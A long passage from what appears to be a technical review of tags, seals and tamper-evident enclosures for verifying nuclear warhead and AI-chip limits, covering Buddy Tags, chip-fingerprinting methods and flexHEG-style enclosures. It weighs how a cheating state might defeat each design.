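New START counted the warheads on deployed missiles but did not limit warheads in storage. Stored warheads would be harder to count under a treaty that limited them, since a warhead is much smaller than a missile and a satellite can't see it in a bunker. Tags would suit this task, but inspected countries have several reasons to refuse them.

*Buddy Tag's Motion Sensing and Analysis Subsystem* (Jordan, 1991), written when missiles were still the main concern, sets out objections to attaching tags to weapons. To apply and read an attached tag properly, inspectors need direct access to a major part of the weapon. The host may fear that the tag could interfere with the weapon or help an enemy target it. The host may also object to what inspectors could learn over time by tracking a uniquely identified weapon. If they kept finding warhead 31 at a repair depot,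 they would learn something about its reliability, and if they saw it at three bases in a year, they would learn how the host moves its weapons.

These concerns are more serious for some tags than for others. A painted number emits no signal and is unlikely to affect how a weapon works, but it reveals the weapon's history just as well as an electronic tag does. Jordan called it debatable whether the objections outweighed the benefits and left the decision to governments. So hosts have not permanently ruled out attached tags, but designers have good reason to expect a refusal.

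At an event summarized by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), a speaker named Moon cited safety, security and the possible exposure of sensitive information as arguments against tagging individual warheads. His team instead built two fictional but realistic inventories, one American and one Russian, to show how a database could track the status of every warhead. However, without a mark on the warhead, an inspector would have trouble matching it to a database entry.

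### Fifty warheads and 49 tags

With the Buddy Tag, the inspecting state gives the host one tag for each warhead the host declares. The host keeps the tags at the same sites as the warheads, and when a warhead moves to another site, a tag must go with it, though it can be any tag. During an inspection, the host must present one genuine tag for every warhead at the site, and each tag must show that it has not moved since the inspecting state announced the visit. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017) compares the tag to a passport.

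Suppose a site holds 50 warheads but only 49 tags. At noon on Monday, the inspecting state announces a visit. The site stops all traffic, and the host has until 1 p.m. to switch on the tags. At 2 p.m. on Tuesday, the inspector enters the room where the tags are. She checks that each tag is genuine and that nobody has opened it, then reads its light. In the version DeLand and colleagues built, red means the tag has moved. Yellow means it has stayed still but has been on for less than the required time, which is 24 hours in this example. Green means it has stayed still for at least that long.

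All 49 tags are green, but the inspector views the warheads from a distance and counts 50. She has found a violation without touching a warhead, learning which one is extra, or visiting any other site.

The host might try to bring in a fiftieth tag from another site. If he switches it on before the drive, the motion sensor turns it red. If he switches it on when it arrives at 4 p.m. on Monday, it has been on for only 22 hours when the inspector reads it, so it is still yellow. The deadline for switching on the tags must leave too little time for a tag to arrive from another site. If the nearest other site is 300 kilometers away, a helicopter flying at 250 kilometers per hour could bring a tag in 72 minutes.

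He might also make a fiftieth tag, but he would then have to forge whatever identifier the real ones carry. DeLand and colleagues chose the reflective particle tag for this purpose because the host's objections to attaching it to a warhead don't apply to a box in another room.

It would be simpler to remove the extra warhead from the site after the inspection is announced. The tags can't detect this, so someone has to watch the perimeter from the announcement until the inspection ends. Attached tags have the same limitation, but Jordan was considering missiles, which are much harder to smuggle out than warheads. DeLand and colleagues excluded this problem from their project.

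The system also works across many sites. In their 2016 talk, Glaser and colleagues imagine a host who declares 50 warheads but has 60, spread over two sites. However he divides his 50 tags, at least one site will have too few. With more sites, he is less likely to be caught. If he gathers all ten untagged warheads at one of 30 sites and inspectors visit ten different sites a year at random, they have a one-in-three chance of finding the warheads in the first year and about a 70 percent chance within three years.

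The tags can also protect an honest host. Suppose inspectors find five warheads at a maintenance building that nobody had told them about. Under a system of declared locations, this would look like cheating. If the warheads carry five unmoved tags, the inspectors can accept them as part of the permitted stockpile.

A treaty might work without a declared total of warheads. *Buddy Tag CONOPS and Requirements* (Brotz, DeLand and colleagues, 2015), an early plan for the project, would give each side one tag for every warhead the treaty allows. A side with fewer warheads than the limit would have spare tags and would not have to reveal how many warheads it owned.

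### Detecting a stealthy move

The motion sensor has to detect a careful attempt to move the tag without being set off by trucks, trains or minor earthquakes. A false alarm would amount to accusing the host of violating a nuclear treaty, so Jordan wanted a false-alarm rate of practically zero.

Her version used three quartz accelerometers at right angles to one another. Software integrated each signal twice, which turns acceleration into displacement, and kept only changes that took between about 1 and 100 seconds. This removed the steady pull of gravity, the slow drift of the sensors as they warmed up, and most rapid vibration. The software then combined the three signals into one number and raised an alarm if that number crossed a threshold.

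Jordan reported that the sensor could detect an acceleration of 10 millionths of a *g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. To see whether ordinary disturbances would hide such a small signal, her team drove a truck loaded to 60,000 pounds over a speed bump four feet from the sensor. They also recorded a locomotive passing 12 feet away at 45 miles per hour. After processing, the signal of 10 millionths of a *g* stood out clearly from both. Military aircraft overhead had little effect. Data from a seismic station showed that a magnitude 5 earthquake about 140 kilometers away would produce a much smaller signal than the one the sensor was meant to detect.

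She also claimed that not even a state could move a tag gently enough to stay below this level. The claim is plausible for any vehicle on a road, though her tests covered background noise and small movements, not a determined attempt to carry the tag away. In theory, a vehicle that accelerated at just under 10 millionths of a *g* for 12 hours and then braked equally gently for another 12 would stay below the level and cover about 180 kilometers. But it would have to travel without a jolt, and tilting the sensor by six ten-thousandths of a degree within a few seconds would produce a signal of the same size.

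### The 2017 prototype

Jordan expected the finished tag to be the size of a briefcase. In 2015 the State Department funded Princeton and Sandia to find out what newer electronics could do. According to slides from a review of that project (Glaser, 2021), the budget was $150,000, enough for a demonstration but not a treaty-ready device.

The team used a Raspberry Pi 3 hobbyist computer and a STIM300, a commercial motion sensor that combines accelerometers, gyroscopes and tilt sensors. The sensor can measure changes as small as 2 millionths of a *g*. Glaser and colleagues list its price as $8,600. They also considered a $15 accelerometer, but its resolution was 500 times coarser. Sandia built a welded aluminum box with a small window for the lights and holes for a loop seal such as the Cobra.

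The batteries lasted a little over 24 hours. That would cover a one-day notice period but perhaps not a two-day one, and it was far short of the ten-year lifetime the team wanted. Jordan, who reviewed the new design, suggested leaving the tags switched off until an inspection is announced. This saves power and prevents the tags from recording anything about the host's routine between visits.

The team required the tag to raise an alarm if it moved more than one meter and to stay quiet if it moved less than 0.75 meters. They admitted that these distances were arbitrary. Such distances are also hard to measure with an accelerometer, because small errors build up. If the sensor reads too high by a constant *b*, the error in its calculated position after time *t* is ½*bt*². For a *b* of 2 millionths of a *g*, this error exceeds one meter after a little over five minutes and reaches about 73 kilometers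 after a day. Glaser and colleagues proposed limiting the error by assuming that the tag is at rest until its acceleration crosses a threshold, but then the host can try to move the tag gently enough to stay below the threshold.

The reviewers, who also included Ross Hymel and Keith Tolk, recommended returning to the original design's limit on acceleration. They warned that the tag must also track rotation. Otherwise a host could push it half a meter, turn it around, and push it another half meter in the same direction. The sensor would register the second push as a move backwards, canceling out the first.

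One suggestion was to use satellite navigation to show that a tag didn't come from another site. A receiver costs less than $20 and is accurate to a few meters, which is enough for this purpose. However, it needs a radio signal, which could be blocked if the tag has to sit in a bunker or in the shielded storeroom that Jordan had offered to hosts who worried about targeting. The host could also try to feed the receiver a false signal.

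The first tests of the new software used recordings with industrial noise in the background. Glaser's slides call for more tests with slower vibrations and for measuring the smallest acceleration the tag could detect. *Verifying Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals*, a later paper in the *IEEE Sensors Journal*, describes a rebuilt detector with a different accelerometer and extensive indoor and outdoor measurements.

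The reviewers considered the tag completely dependent on its enclosure and its identifier, so good motion detection would not be enough. If the host can open the box, he can disable the sensor. In 2017 a vulnerability analysis was still last on the team's list of next steps. Cost was another obstacle. The enclosure cost about as much as the sensor, and at about $17,000 for the pair, 5,000 tags would cost roughly $86 million.

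### A count without an identity

Buddy Tags show that a site has no more warheads than tags. They don't show that a particular warhead is the one an inspector saw last year, because the host may pair any tag with any warhead. This is by design, to prevent inspectors from following a warhead through its life, but it also leaves them without continuity of knowledge about any warhead.

The loose pairing also complicates sampling. If inspectors visit only one of a site's five bunkers, the host could offer them tags that belong with warheads in the other four. The reviewers therefore wanted the host to assign tags to particular warheads or bunkers at the start of each inspection. The host could change these assignments between inspections, so they would reveal little about its operations.

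The most persistent objection to the concept is that the host could replace real warheads with dummies. Suppose the host has 50 warheads and 50 tags, hides ten of the warheads, and puts ten dummies in their place. The inspector counts 50 of each and finds no discrepancy. The host hasn't yet exceeded the limit, since it still owns 50 real warheads. But if the treaty later lowers the limit to 40, the host can surrender ten tags, send the dummies for dismantlement, and keep all 50 real warheads.

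DeLand and colleagues suggest seals on the warhead containers or radiation measurements on a random sample. Either would bring inspectors closer to the warheads, which the Buddy Tag was meant to avoid. They also point out that the ten hidden warheads would need guards, storage and maintenance outside the declared system, and that finding even one without a tag would prove a violation. The risk of discovery is a weak deterrent, however, unless inspectors can demand access to suspicious sites.

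## Random-pattern tags made for chips and electronic enclosures

Electronics researchers have designed random-pattern tags small enough for a chip package, and others that fill the box around a circuit board. A camera outside the item records the pattern of some tags, as with the reflective particle tag. Others contain their own sensor and respond electronically to an inspector. Most of the designers wanted to stop criminals who sell recycled or relabeled chips, and few tested their designs against a careful copy of a particular tag.

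### Gold particles on silicon

*Authentication through residual attention-based processing of tampered optical responses* (Wilson, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying chips by scattered gold particles. The researchers, at Purdue University in Indiana, dried a drop of water containing gold particles 75 nanometers across on clean silicon, where the particles settled at random. They then photographed the silicon through a dark-field microscope, which lights the surface at an angle so that flat areas look black and each particle appears as a bright spot.

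Software finds the center of each spot and records the distance between every pair in a table called the distance matrix. Three particles at the corners of a right triangle might be 3, 4 and 5 micrometers apart, and those distances stay the same however the chip lies under the microscope. The reader therefore doesn't need the careful alignment that BDM's reader did. But the matrix contains less information than its size suggests. Wilson and colleagues used the 56 largest spots, which gives 1,540 distances, and a forger who puts 56 particles in the right places reproduces all of them.

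A neural network called RAPTOR (residual, attention-based processing of tampered optical response) compares the matrices from before and after a chip's journey and classifies the differences as ordinary wear or tampering. It uses the sizes of the spots to tell which particle is which. RAPTOR was right 97.6 percent of the time, compared with 91.2 percent for the best of three older methods, which averages the distance from each particle to the nearest one in the other image.

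*AI-powered optical detection to thwart counterfeit chips* (2024), a summary from the optics society SPIE, mentions 10,000 images that the team made by cutting about 2,400 particles out of 40 real images and pasting them into new random arrangements. These images trained the software that finds the particles. The team trained RAPTOR itself on separate computer-generated patterns and simulated the damage too. To imitate wear, they moved every particle a random distance, typically about 5 percent of the image's width. To imitate tampering, they moved the particles by 3.5 to 10 percent, tore the pattern along a line, and in the harder cases filled the gap with new particles. They did not heat, scrape or tear a real tag in the published tests.

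Physics World's *AI-assisted photonic detector identifies fake semiconductor chips* reports that the team embedded gold particles in chip packaging, but the paper mentions only bare silicon samples. Molding resin is rougher than silicon and itself scatters light, so the particles might be harder to find in resin.

The score of 97.6 percent gives little information about how well RAPTOR would detect a deliberate copy. In each simulated pair, the second pattern was made from the first, so the test resembles an attack in which someone tears a genuine tag and repairs it. RAPTOR doesn't require the particles to be exactly in place, although Alexander Kildishev, who led the project, told Physics World that anyone swapping the chip would have to put them all back in their original locations. The simulated image corresponds to a square about 66 micrometers wide, so 5 percent wear moves a particle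 by roughly 3 micrometers, which is far larger than the errors chip factories make in positioning features. A forger's copy with errors of that size and matching spot sizes would look like a worn original.

The team chose 5 percent as a pessimistic assumption. A counterfeiter would need to make a better copy to defeat a version that tolerated less wear, but the pattern would still be flat and so, by Tolk's rule, possible to duplicate.

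In 2026 another Purdue laboratory made a tag from a thin gold film that breaks up into microscopic islands. Purdue University's *Gold nanoparticles create an unclonable security feature* describes test areas about a fifth as wide as a human hair. A neural network converts an image of each area into a list of numbers, and is trained to produce similar lists for images of the same area and very different lists for images of different areas. The system identified areas with 99.9 percent accuracy and kept working when the researchers changed the colors or shifted the view by up to 20 percent. An older method that reduces each image to black and white failed most of the tests.

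These tests cover faults in the photograph but not forgery. A system that always picks the closest known tag would also pick the original when shown a good forgery of it. The team built a QR code half a millimeter wide with thousands of such areas inside, and team member Junyuan Lu argues that combining thousands makes an item statistically impossible to forge. Combining them does rule out an accidental match, but a forger with a machine that can copy one area can use it to copy the rest.

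### The surface of the package itself

A molded package already has a random surface, so the manufacturer doesn't have to add one. *COUNTERFOIL* (Dhanuskodi, Li and Holcomb) traces the randomness to several sources. The mold prints its roughness onto the resin, and that roughness changes as residue builds up in the mold. The resin contains filler particles 20 to 100 micrometers across in unpredictable positions, and it shrinks and forms tiny voids as it cures.

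In this scheme, the manufacturer puts a small machine-readable label on each chip and photographs a square 2 millimeters wide at a set distance from the label. Software picks out about 4,000 distinctive points in the square, and the manufacturer digitally signs and publishes the list. To check the chip later, a customer photographs it, looks up the label's number, verifies the signature, and counts how many of the points reappear in the same arrangement.

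The researchers tested this on 92 memory chips of two models, using cameras that cost $40 and $390. They always checked a chip with a different camera from the one that had recorded it. The system perfectly separated each genuine chip from chips made in other molds. Chips from the same mold were harder to tell apart. In the worst combination of chip and camera, a threshold that accepted 90 percent of genuine chips also accepted 10 percent of the other chips from the same mold.

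Dhanuskodi and colleagues estimate the chance of an accidental match at 5.6 × 10⁻³⁶. They assume that each point has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching by accident, independently of the others, and that the verifier accepts a chip only if more than 48 points match. The estimate applies only to chips from different molds. In another test, chips from the same mold had an average of 56 matching points, which would be enough to pass.

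Dhanuskodi and colleagues included the same-mold comparisons to represent an adversary who steals the manufacturer's mold. Of all the package tests, this comes closest to a deliberate forgery, but a better-funded forger would also measure the genuine surface and try to reproduce it. They point out that this would require features about 10 micrometers across, too fine for a high-end printer to print reliably. That rules out printing a copy on a label, but not engraving one with a laser or molding one from a rubber cast of the original. To test durability, the team also wore down chips with polishing grit in a rock tumbler, which imitates rough handling but not an attacker who wants to preserve or copy certain features.

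A phone may be enough to read a package. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2024), in *Chip-Surface Based Visual Authentication for Integrated Circuits*, use the glossy points on the resin, which light up and go dark as a lamp moves, much like flakes of hematite. They call their work the first of its kind, although COUNTERFOIL had already identified chips from ordinary photographs. The check works as follows:

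1. The operator films the chip for three or four seconds while moving a lamp toward it.
2. Software takes ten frames at random from this video and ten from the reference video, and marks the brightest 100 to 200 pixels in each.
3. It compares all 100 pairs of frames and counts the bright pixels that coincide to within one pixel.
4. It keeps the highest count, but sets the score to zero if at least a quarter of the pairs have no bright pixels in common.

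Because the system keeps only the best pair, the operator doesn't have to put the lamp exactly where it was before, but a flat copy is also easier to pass off. A forgery had to match under about half of BDM's lamps, but here a printed copy could get a high count by matching at a single lamp position. The last step gives some protection because a print shows the same spots in every frame and may share none with reference frames lit from other angles. Liu and colleagues did not test a print.

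The researchers designed the method with 24 videos of eight memory chips, then collected 108 videos of 36 chips of another type. They report an equal error rate of 0.0008, meaning that at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, each happens about once in 1,250 checks. The scores for matching and non-matching chips did not overlap, so the researchers estimated this rate by fitting curves to the scores and calculating how much the curves overlapped. Fitting bell curves instead would have given a rate about 270 times lower. The experiment shows that the method works on a few dozen chips, but the error rate on a million chips is still almost unknown.

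Liu and colleagues compared scans from an office scanner with measurements from a confocal microscope, which maps the height of a surface precisely. The correlation was about 0.53 when both showed the same chip and 0.04 when they showed different chips, so the scanner was recording real features of the surface. Shifting a height map by about 21 micrometers was enough to lower its correlation with the unshifted map below 0.5. An inspector who photographs a package therefore needs to align the image very precisely, by hand or with software.

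Other methods add a material to the package or look beneath its surface. A patent reproduced on uspto.report covers mixing magnetic particles or quantum dots into the molding compound. Applied DNA Sciences marks products with plant DNA. Dhanuskodi and colleagues report that it had marked more than 700,000 microchips in work with the US Defense Logistics Agency. That work shows that a manufacturer can add a tag on an industrial scale, but it doesn't show that a state would find the tag hard to copy.

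*BumpPrint* (2026) uses ultrasound to image the solder bumps inside a package and derives a fingerprint from their small irregularities. This could be more useful to an arms-control inspector than a surface fingerprint, because replacing a die held by such bumps would mean melting or breaking them. A surface fingerprint would survive the replacement if the host left that part of the resin intact.

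COUNTERFOIL, like most tags on packages, relies on the assumption that nobody can easily take a die out of its package and put in another. Its designers acknowledge this and add that a counterfeiter would gain nothing from the swap, because each forgery would destroy a genuine chip.

### Glitter around a circuit board

*Glitter PUF* (Moeskops, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2025) describes a tag whose reader, a camera, is inside the item. The team, at Delft University of Technology, mounted a wide-angle camera and five small lamps on a circuit board, poured clear resin mixed with glitter over the board, and closed everything in a light-tight box. The camera photographs the reflections from the glitter. Drilling through the resin removes or disturbs some of the glitter, which changes the picture.

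The device doesn't send the picture to anyone. It uses the picture to compute an encryption key, without which it can't read its own protected memory:

1. It takes 20 pictures, averages them to reduce noise, and, in the more compact of the settings tested, increases the contrast and converts the result to gray.
2. It keeps only the 20 percent of pixels that changed least when the team heated and cooled the device.
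3. It rounds the brightness of each pixel to one of a set of widely spaced levels. With levels 11 steps apart on a scale of 0 to 255, a pixel can drift about five steps without changing the result.
4. It groups the pixels in threes, which gives about 539,000 segments of 24 bits, and combines each segment with a stored random number.
5. It joins all the segments and puts them through a hash function, which produces the key.

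A hash function gives a completely different output if even one bit of its input changes, so the device is very sensitive to tampering and almost as sensitive to noise. If 0.01 percent of the segments (54 of them) came out wrong in cold weather, the device would lose access to its memory unless further error correction repaired them.

The team ran the prototype through 23 temperature cycles between −10 and +60 °C. The picture changed at first and then stabilized, so they recommend taking the reference picture only after about 20 cycles. Nearly all segments were then correct, though a few were still lost at one of the settings they tried.

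They also drilled into the resin with bits from 0.1 to 3 millimeters across. After each hole, only a small fraction of the segments were correct, and they concluded that the device detects holes as small as 0.1 millimeters. But they also report that a picture taken just before the drilling scored about as badly as one taken after the 0.1-millimeter hole. Something other than the drill had already changed the picture, so the test doesn't show that the device detected the smallest hole. With a stricter setting, the share of correct segments began to fall sharply at about 1 millimeter, which is better evidence of detection at that size.

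Ideally, every flake would affect every pixel, so that the camera would detect a hole anywhere in the resin. In the prototype, a hole mostly changed the part of the picture near it and hardly changed the far side. The exposures were also long, typically 40 to 55 seconds. At 45 seconds each, 20 pictures take 15 minutes, which Moeskops and colleagues accept for a prototype but not for a product. They suggest brighter lamps and smaller, more transparent particles.

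The host can't photograph the glitter without opening the box, whereas he can photograph a reflective particle tag. The device can also check itself every time it starts, so it can detect drilling done while it was unplugged. But an inspector can't use her own camera, so she has to trust that the one in the box is working, that the software computes the key from the picture, and that nobody recorded the key when the device was new. An attacker might also try to reach the camera's wiring and feed in a stored picture, although he would have to get through the glitter first.

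### SecuritySeal

Sandia's SecuritySeal came out of arms-control research. *New tamper-detecting seal is tough to fool* (Salem, 2015) describes a prototype slightly larger than a credit card that an inspector sticks across the opening of a container. It includes a film containing a complex circuit whose resistances vary slightly from one seal to the next. Lifting or sliding the film changes these resistances.

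The seal measures its own resistances and derives a private key from them. It needs this key to respond correctly to a challenge from an inspector's reader. If a host peels the seal off, the resistances and the key change, so the seal responds incorrectly even if he reattaches it perfectly. This would also prevent transfer, the main weakness of an ordinary sticker. The reader can work remotely, and the inspector doesn't have to line up a camera or judge whether a scratch is a sign of tampering.

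As with the Glitter PUF, the seal must produce exactly the same key every time. Resistance changes with temperature and age, so the seal must tolerate small changes, and a host might be able to lift the film gently enough to stay within that tolerance. Salem quotes one of the laboratory's managers as saying that nobody can counterfeit the seal's signature, but the announcement gives no error rates and describes no attacks. Unlike a patch of hematite, the seal also depends on its electronics, because a host who extracted the key would no longer need the film intact.

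Jason Hamlet and Todd Bauer came up with the idea in 2009, and in 2015 Sandia was looking for companies to license it. They thought it could be made small enough for a medicine bottle, approaching the size of a large chip package.

### The SHIELD dielet

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sought an even smaller device through its SHIELD program: a chip 0.1 millimeters square that could fit inside another chip's package and authenticate it. Two teams, led by Northrop Grumman and the research institute SRI International, built versions of this "dielet." CALCE, an electronics center at the University of Maryland, gives a target cost of about one cent for Northrop's version.

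*SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, 2018) describes SRI's version. Each dielet contains a 256-bit secret key, and a server keeps a copy. A handheld reader connected to a phone or tablet powers the dielet by radio and passes it a challenge from the server. The dielet encrypts its answer with the key, and the server checks it. The exchange takes one or two seconds. The team placed a dielet in a small well in the package of a real Xilinx programmable chip, and they suggest gluing it to the surface of packages that have no well.

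SRI's dielet uses a key stored during manufacture rather than a random pattern in the material. A correct answer shows that the dielet is present, but the inspector needs separate evidence that it is still in its original package, so the designers added sensors. Serge Leef, who managed the program at DARPA, said in AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics* that the dielet can detect heating and X-rays, and that an attempt to remove it will either destroy it or set off the sensors.

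The engineering laboratory Draper built a heat sensor that needs no battery. It stores electric charge, some of which leaks away when the chip gets hot enough. Draper measured the voltage that remained after repeated soldering cycles, each with about 90 seconds above 200 °C. A host who desolders a package would have to heat it similarly, which would leave a trace. But the factory also heats the package when it first solders it to a board, so the sensor has to distinguish one cycle from two. An X-ray sensor has a similar drawback, because an inspector who X-rays the package to look at the die would set it off.

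Leef said the teams had demonstrated the concept at technology readiness level 6, which normally means a prototype working in realistic conditions. He also said DARPA was looking for organizations to adopt the concept. His account includes no figures for how often the tamper detection worked.

SHIELD's sensors are inside the package and its reader is outside, so any inspector with a reader and a connection to the server can check a chip without unpacking its circuit board. However, the server holds the same secret keys as the dielets, which gives SHIELD the same weakness as the electronic optical seal with its shared key. That is acceptable within one country's supply chain, where the Pentagon or a manufacturer can run the server. Two hostile states would need a version with digital signatures, and would have to agree on who installs the keys.

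### Counterfeiters and states

DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* describes SHIELD's goal as making counterfeiting too complex and time-consuming to be profitable. COUNTERFOIL has the same goal, and its designers explicitly exclude states that might spend large sums on a few forgeries to attack an important system. This goal is reasonable for protecting ordinary chips, but it leaves out such states, which are the most important opponents in arms control.

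Suppose a machine that copies package surfaces costs $5 million to develop, and each copy then costs $2. A counterfeiter who sells chips for $10 makes $8 on each, so he has to sell 625,000 to recover the development cost. A state that wants to hide 2,000 AI accelerators would pay about $2,500 per copy, a small addition to the price of a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars. For a verification chip, it might spend the full $5 million on one copy if that chip let it falsify the reports from an entire data center.

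The argument that nobody would sacrifice a genuine chip to make a forged one also does not hold for a state. Some of the many accelerators in a host's data center will break down, and the host could carry out a transfer attack by moving the tagged lid or molded surface from a dead one to a working, undeclared one. With a verification chip, the host might willingly destroy a working original to transfer its package.

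A host state also has more time with the genuine item than a counterfeiter, who may have to work from a photograph or a published list of points. The state can keep the real package under a microscope for months and practice on hundreds of identical chips. It may also have influence over the factory that packaged them, and COUNTERFOIL assumes that factory is completely trustworthy.

Some of the differences favor the inspector. Checking a commercial tag has to cost almost nothing and take a fraction of a second. COUNTERFOIL takes about 150 milliseconds, fast enough for a machine that places chips on circuit boards. An inspector who examines 50 accelerators in a day can spend several minutes on each, and her government can afford a better instrument than a $40 camera. She could make a forger's work much harder by lighting the surface from many directions, measuring its height as well as its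 brightness, and comparing several areas that she chooses on the spot.

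## Proposals to seal AI chips and verification hardware

Most proposals to protect AI hardware would enclose the chip in a physical barrier rather than tag it. Their designers disagree about how large the enclosure should be and whether an inspector could rely on it without posting guards. Several suggest borrowing seals and cameras from nuclear verification, but only in general terms. None of the proposals reviewed here includes a design for a reflective particle tag or an IAEA-type seal on a chip package. Such a design may still exist, since Cankaya warns in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that published work is probably only a small part of the work in this field.

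### From the die to the building

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which puts each AI accelerator and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that has access to all the data and instructions going in and out. This processor could sign a statement that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train, without revealing how the developer trained it. Breaking into the enclosure would erase the signing key and could also blow microscopic fuses, permanently disabling the accelerator. All parties to an agreement would monitor the supply chain for the enclosures and guarantee processors. The think tank IFP has published a similar proposal and argues that purely cryptographic alternatives are still far too expensive for AI.

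*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers enclosures around a single chip, an accelerator board, a server tray, a rack, or a whole data center. The guarantee processor could also be part of the accelerator's die. An attacker would then have to alter signals that never leave the silicon, probably with a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire circuits at microscopic scale. But only the accelerator's manufacturer could build this, and nobody could add it to chips already in use.

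A talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, suggested that manufacturers could package valuable chips with an active tamper sensor and a mechanism that destroys the chip during an attack. This mechanism is neither a tag nor a seal, and an inspector who found a destroyed chip would still need a tag to identify it.

Trays and racks are easier to enclose because they come in standard sizes, but a single breach exposes every accelerator inside. Repairs also conflict with Petrie and Aarne's preference never to reopen a closed enclosure. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 accelerators at a US supercomputing center, where technicians physically replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 accelerators has about a 28 percent chance of needing at least one replacement within a year, and about a 73 percent chance within four years. Each time someone opens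 the rack, the inspector loses continuity of knowledge unless she is watching. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare accelerators inside so the rack can keep working after a few failures.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) also calls for protecting racks and buildings, including with shielded rack enclosures and entrances that admit one person at a time. It is meant to prevent the theft of AI models, so it is designed for an operator who wants the protection. Under a treaty, the operator is the host, who has the keys to the racks and may be the one cheating.

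### Evidence of tampering and response to it

Petrie and Aarne distinguish between covert and overt cheaters. A covert cheater wants to stay in the agreement and avoid detection, so an enclosure that only shows tampering may deter them. Evidence of tampering won't deter an overt cheater, who has decided to break the agreement openly. If the agreement is supposed to guarantee what accelerators will do in the future, the enclosure must disable the accelerator before an overt cheater can remove the controls.

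A tamper-responsive enclosure might have a conductor running back and forth through its walls. Sensors would detect a break-in by measuring the conductor's resistance or capacitance, which a drill would change. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. If the sensors detect a break-in, the enclosure might destroy the chip by discharging large capacitors through it or igniting a reactive powder on its surface. Capacitors would suit existing accelerators because they need no change to the die.

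A false alarm would destroy an expensive accelerator, so the sensors need to be very reliable. Hosts may also fear that a rival could trigger the mechanism from abroad. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues would keep the mechanism entirely separate from the guarantee processor.

An enclosure can also work without a battery if it derives its signing key from the electrical properties of a mesh in its walls, much as the Glitter PUF derives its key from resin. Damaging the mesh destroys the key. Petrie and Aarne point out that generating such a key might take seconds, whereas active sensors respond in about a millisecond. The key also travels along wires inside the enclosure, where an attacker might read it with a fine probe or a laser. Losing the key stops the accelerator only if it needs something encrypted with that key, such as its firmware, and a single leaked copy of the firmware could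 then unlock every accelerator.

An enclosure that only has to show tampering would be simpler and faster to build. Petrie and Aarne think the tamper-evident seals and round-the-clock cameras used in nuclear safeguards could be fairly simple to adapt, especially since data centers usually have cameras already.

Those cameras belong to the host, however, so an inspector would need some assurance that the pictures are genuine. For remote inspections of exported chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that each camera have a cryptographic identity and be in view of at least one other camera, which would record any tampering. They would prefer cameras that meet the IAEA's standard, but these are not commercially available.

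### Breaking one seal or ten thousand

Petrie and Aarne concede that people can apparently break some Cold War seals, but they argue that it would still be difficult to break the seals on a large fraction of a data center's accelerators without anyone noticing.

The argument is fairly strong if the host needs thousands of accelerators for the violation, as he would to train a large model in secret. Labor alone wouldn't stop him, because if opening and repairing a seal takes half an hour, ten technicians could get through 10,000 seals in about three months. But they would have to work in front of cameras, and if one attempt in a thousand leaves a visible mark, about ten seals would have one. An inspector would find those marks if she examined every seal, but might miss them if she checked only a sample.

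The argument is weaker if the host has practiced until his attack leaves no marks, because extra seals then make more work for him without raising the chance of detection. The alleged dummy servers in the Supermicro case suggest that even a private group may be able to repeat a crude trick on a large scale.

It also doesn't protect a verification chip that reports on a whole rack or building. The host might need to break only one seal to falsify the reports from hundreds of accelerators, so spending months on it could be worthwhile.

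The cost of each additional break is therefore what matters, and nobody has published a good estimate of it. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. They know of no public break of these devices, although researchers broke an older IBM model. They still expect that states could probably compromise the best enclosures available today, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate.

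Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, makes a similar argument about scale but separates attackers by their resources. Companies avoiding fees or reporting rules would mostly attack software. Well-funded groups might manipulate a chip's voltage or measure its power use. States have laboratories that can open a chip and edit its circuits, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to do this to thousands of chips one by one. The standard for states should therefore be the IAEA's, under which an attack may be possible as long as it leaves evidence that inspectors can find later, for example by cutting open sample chips or spotting inconsistencies in a registry.

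This conclusion is reasonable for attacks on the die, but Ansari's cost argument doesn't automatically extend to tags and seals on the package, because prying off a lid takes ordinary tools and far less time than rewiring a circuit. Ansari also considers a compromised supply chain a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, and a seal applied after the chip leaves the factory doesn't protect against that.

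### How soon the hardware could be ready

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware by how close they are to use. Inspectors could visit data centers now. A chip registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research. The flexHEG design still needs research and development, which on Ansari's scale means it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. For identifying chips with PUFs, Ansari cites a study by Arslan that calls for more research on security and feasibility.

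Ansari based these ratings on a review of published work and did not test any devices. The favorable rating for registries also covers the record-keeping system, which is much easier to build than a reliable link between each entry and one particular chip.

Even a finished design would take years to come into wide use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new security hardware to all the leading accelerator designs might take one to four years, and that older accelerators would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Ansari cites a similar estimate by Aarne and others of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for deployment.

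Retrofitting could be faster. A third party might build the verification chip into a replacement for an existing part, such as the network card that connects an accelerator to the rest of the cluster. But a host could disconnect an added part more easily than one built into the die, so this approach depends more on an enclosure around both the part and the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG systems ready for large-scale use by 2027. Cankaya's 2026 list of open research questions still included a tamper-evident enclosure that manufacturers could produce quickly in large numbers and fit to existing hardware.

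### Guarding the cables instead

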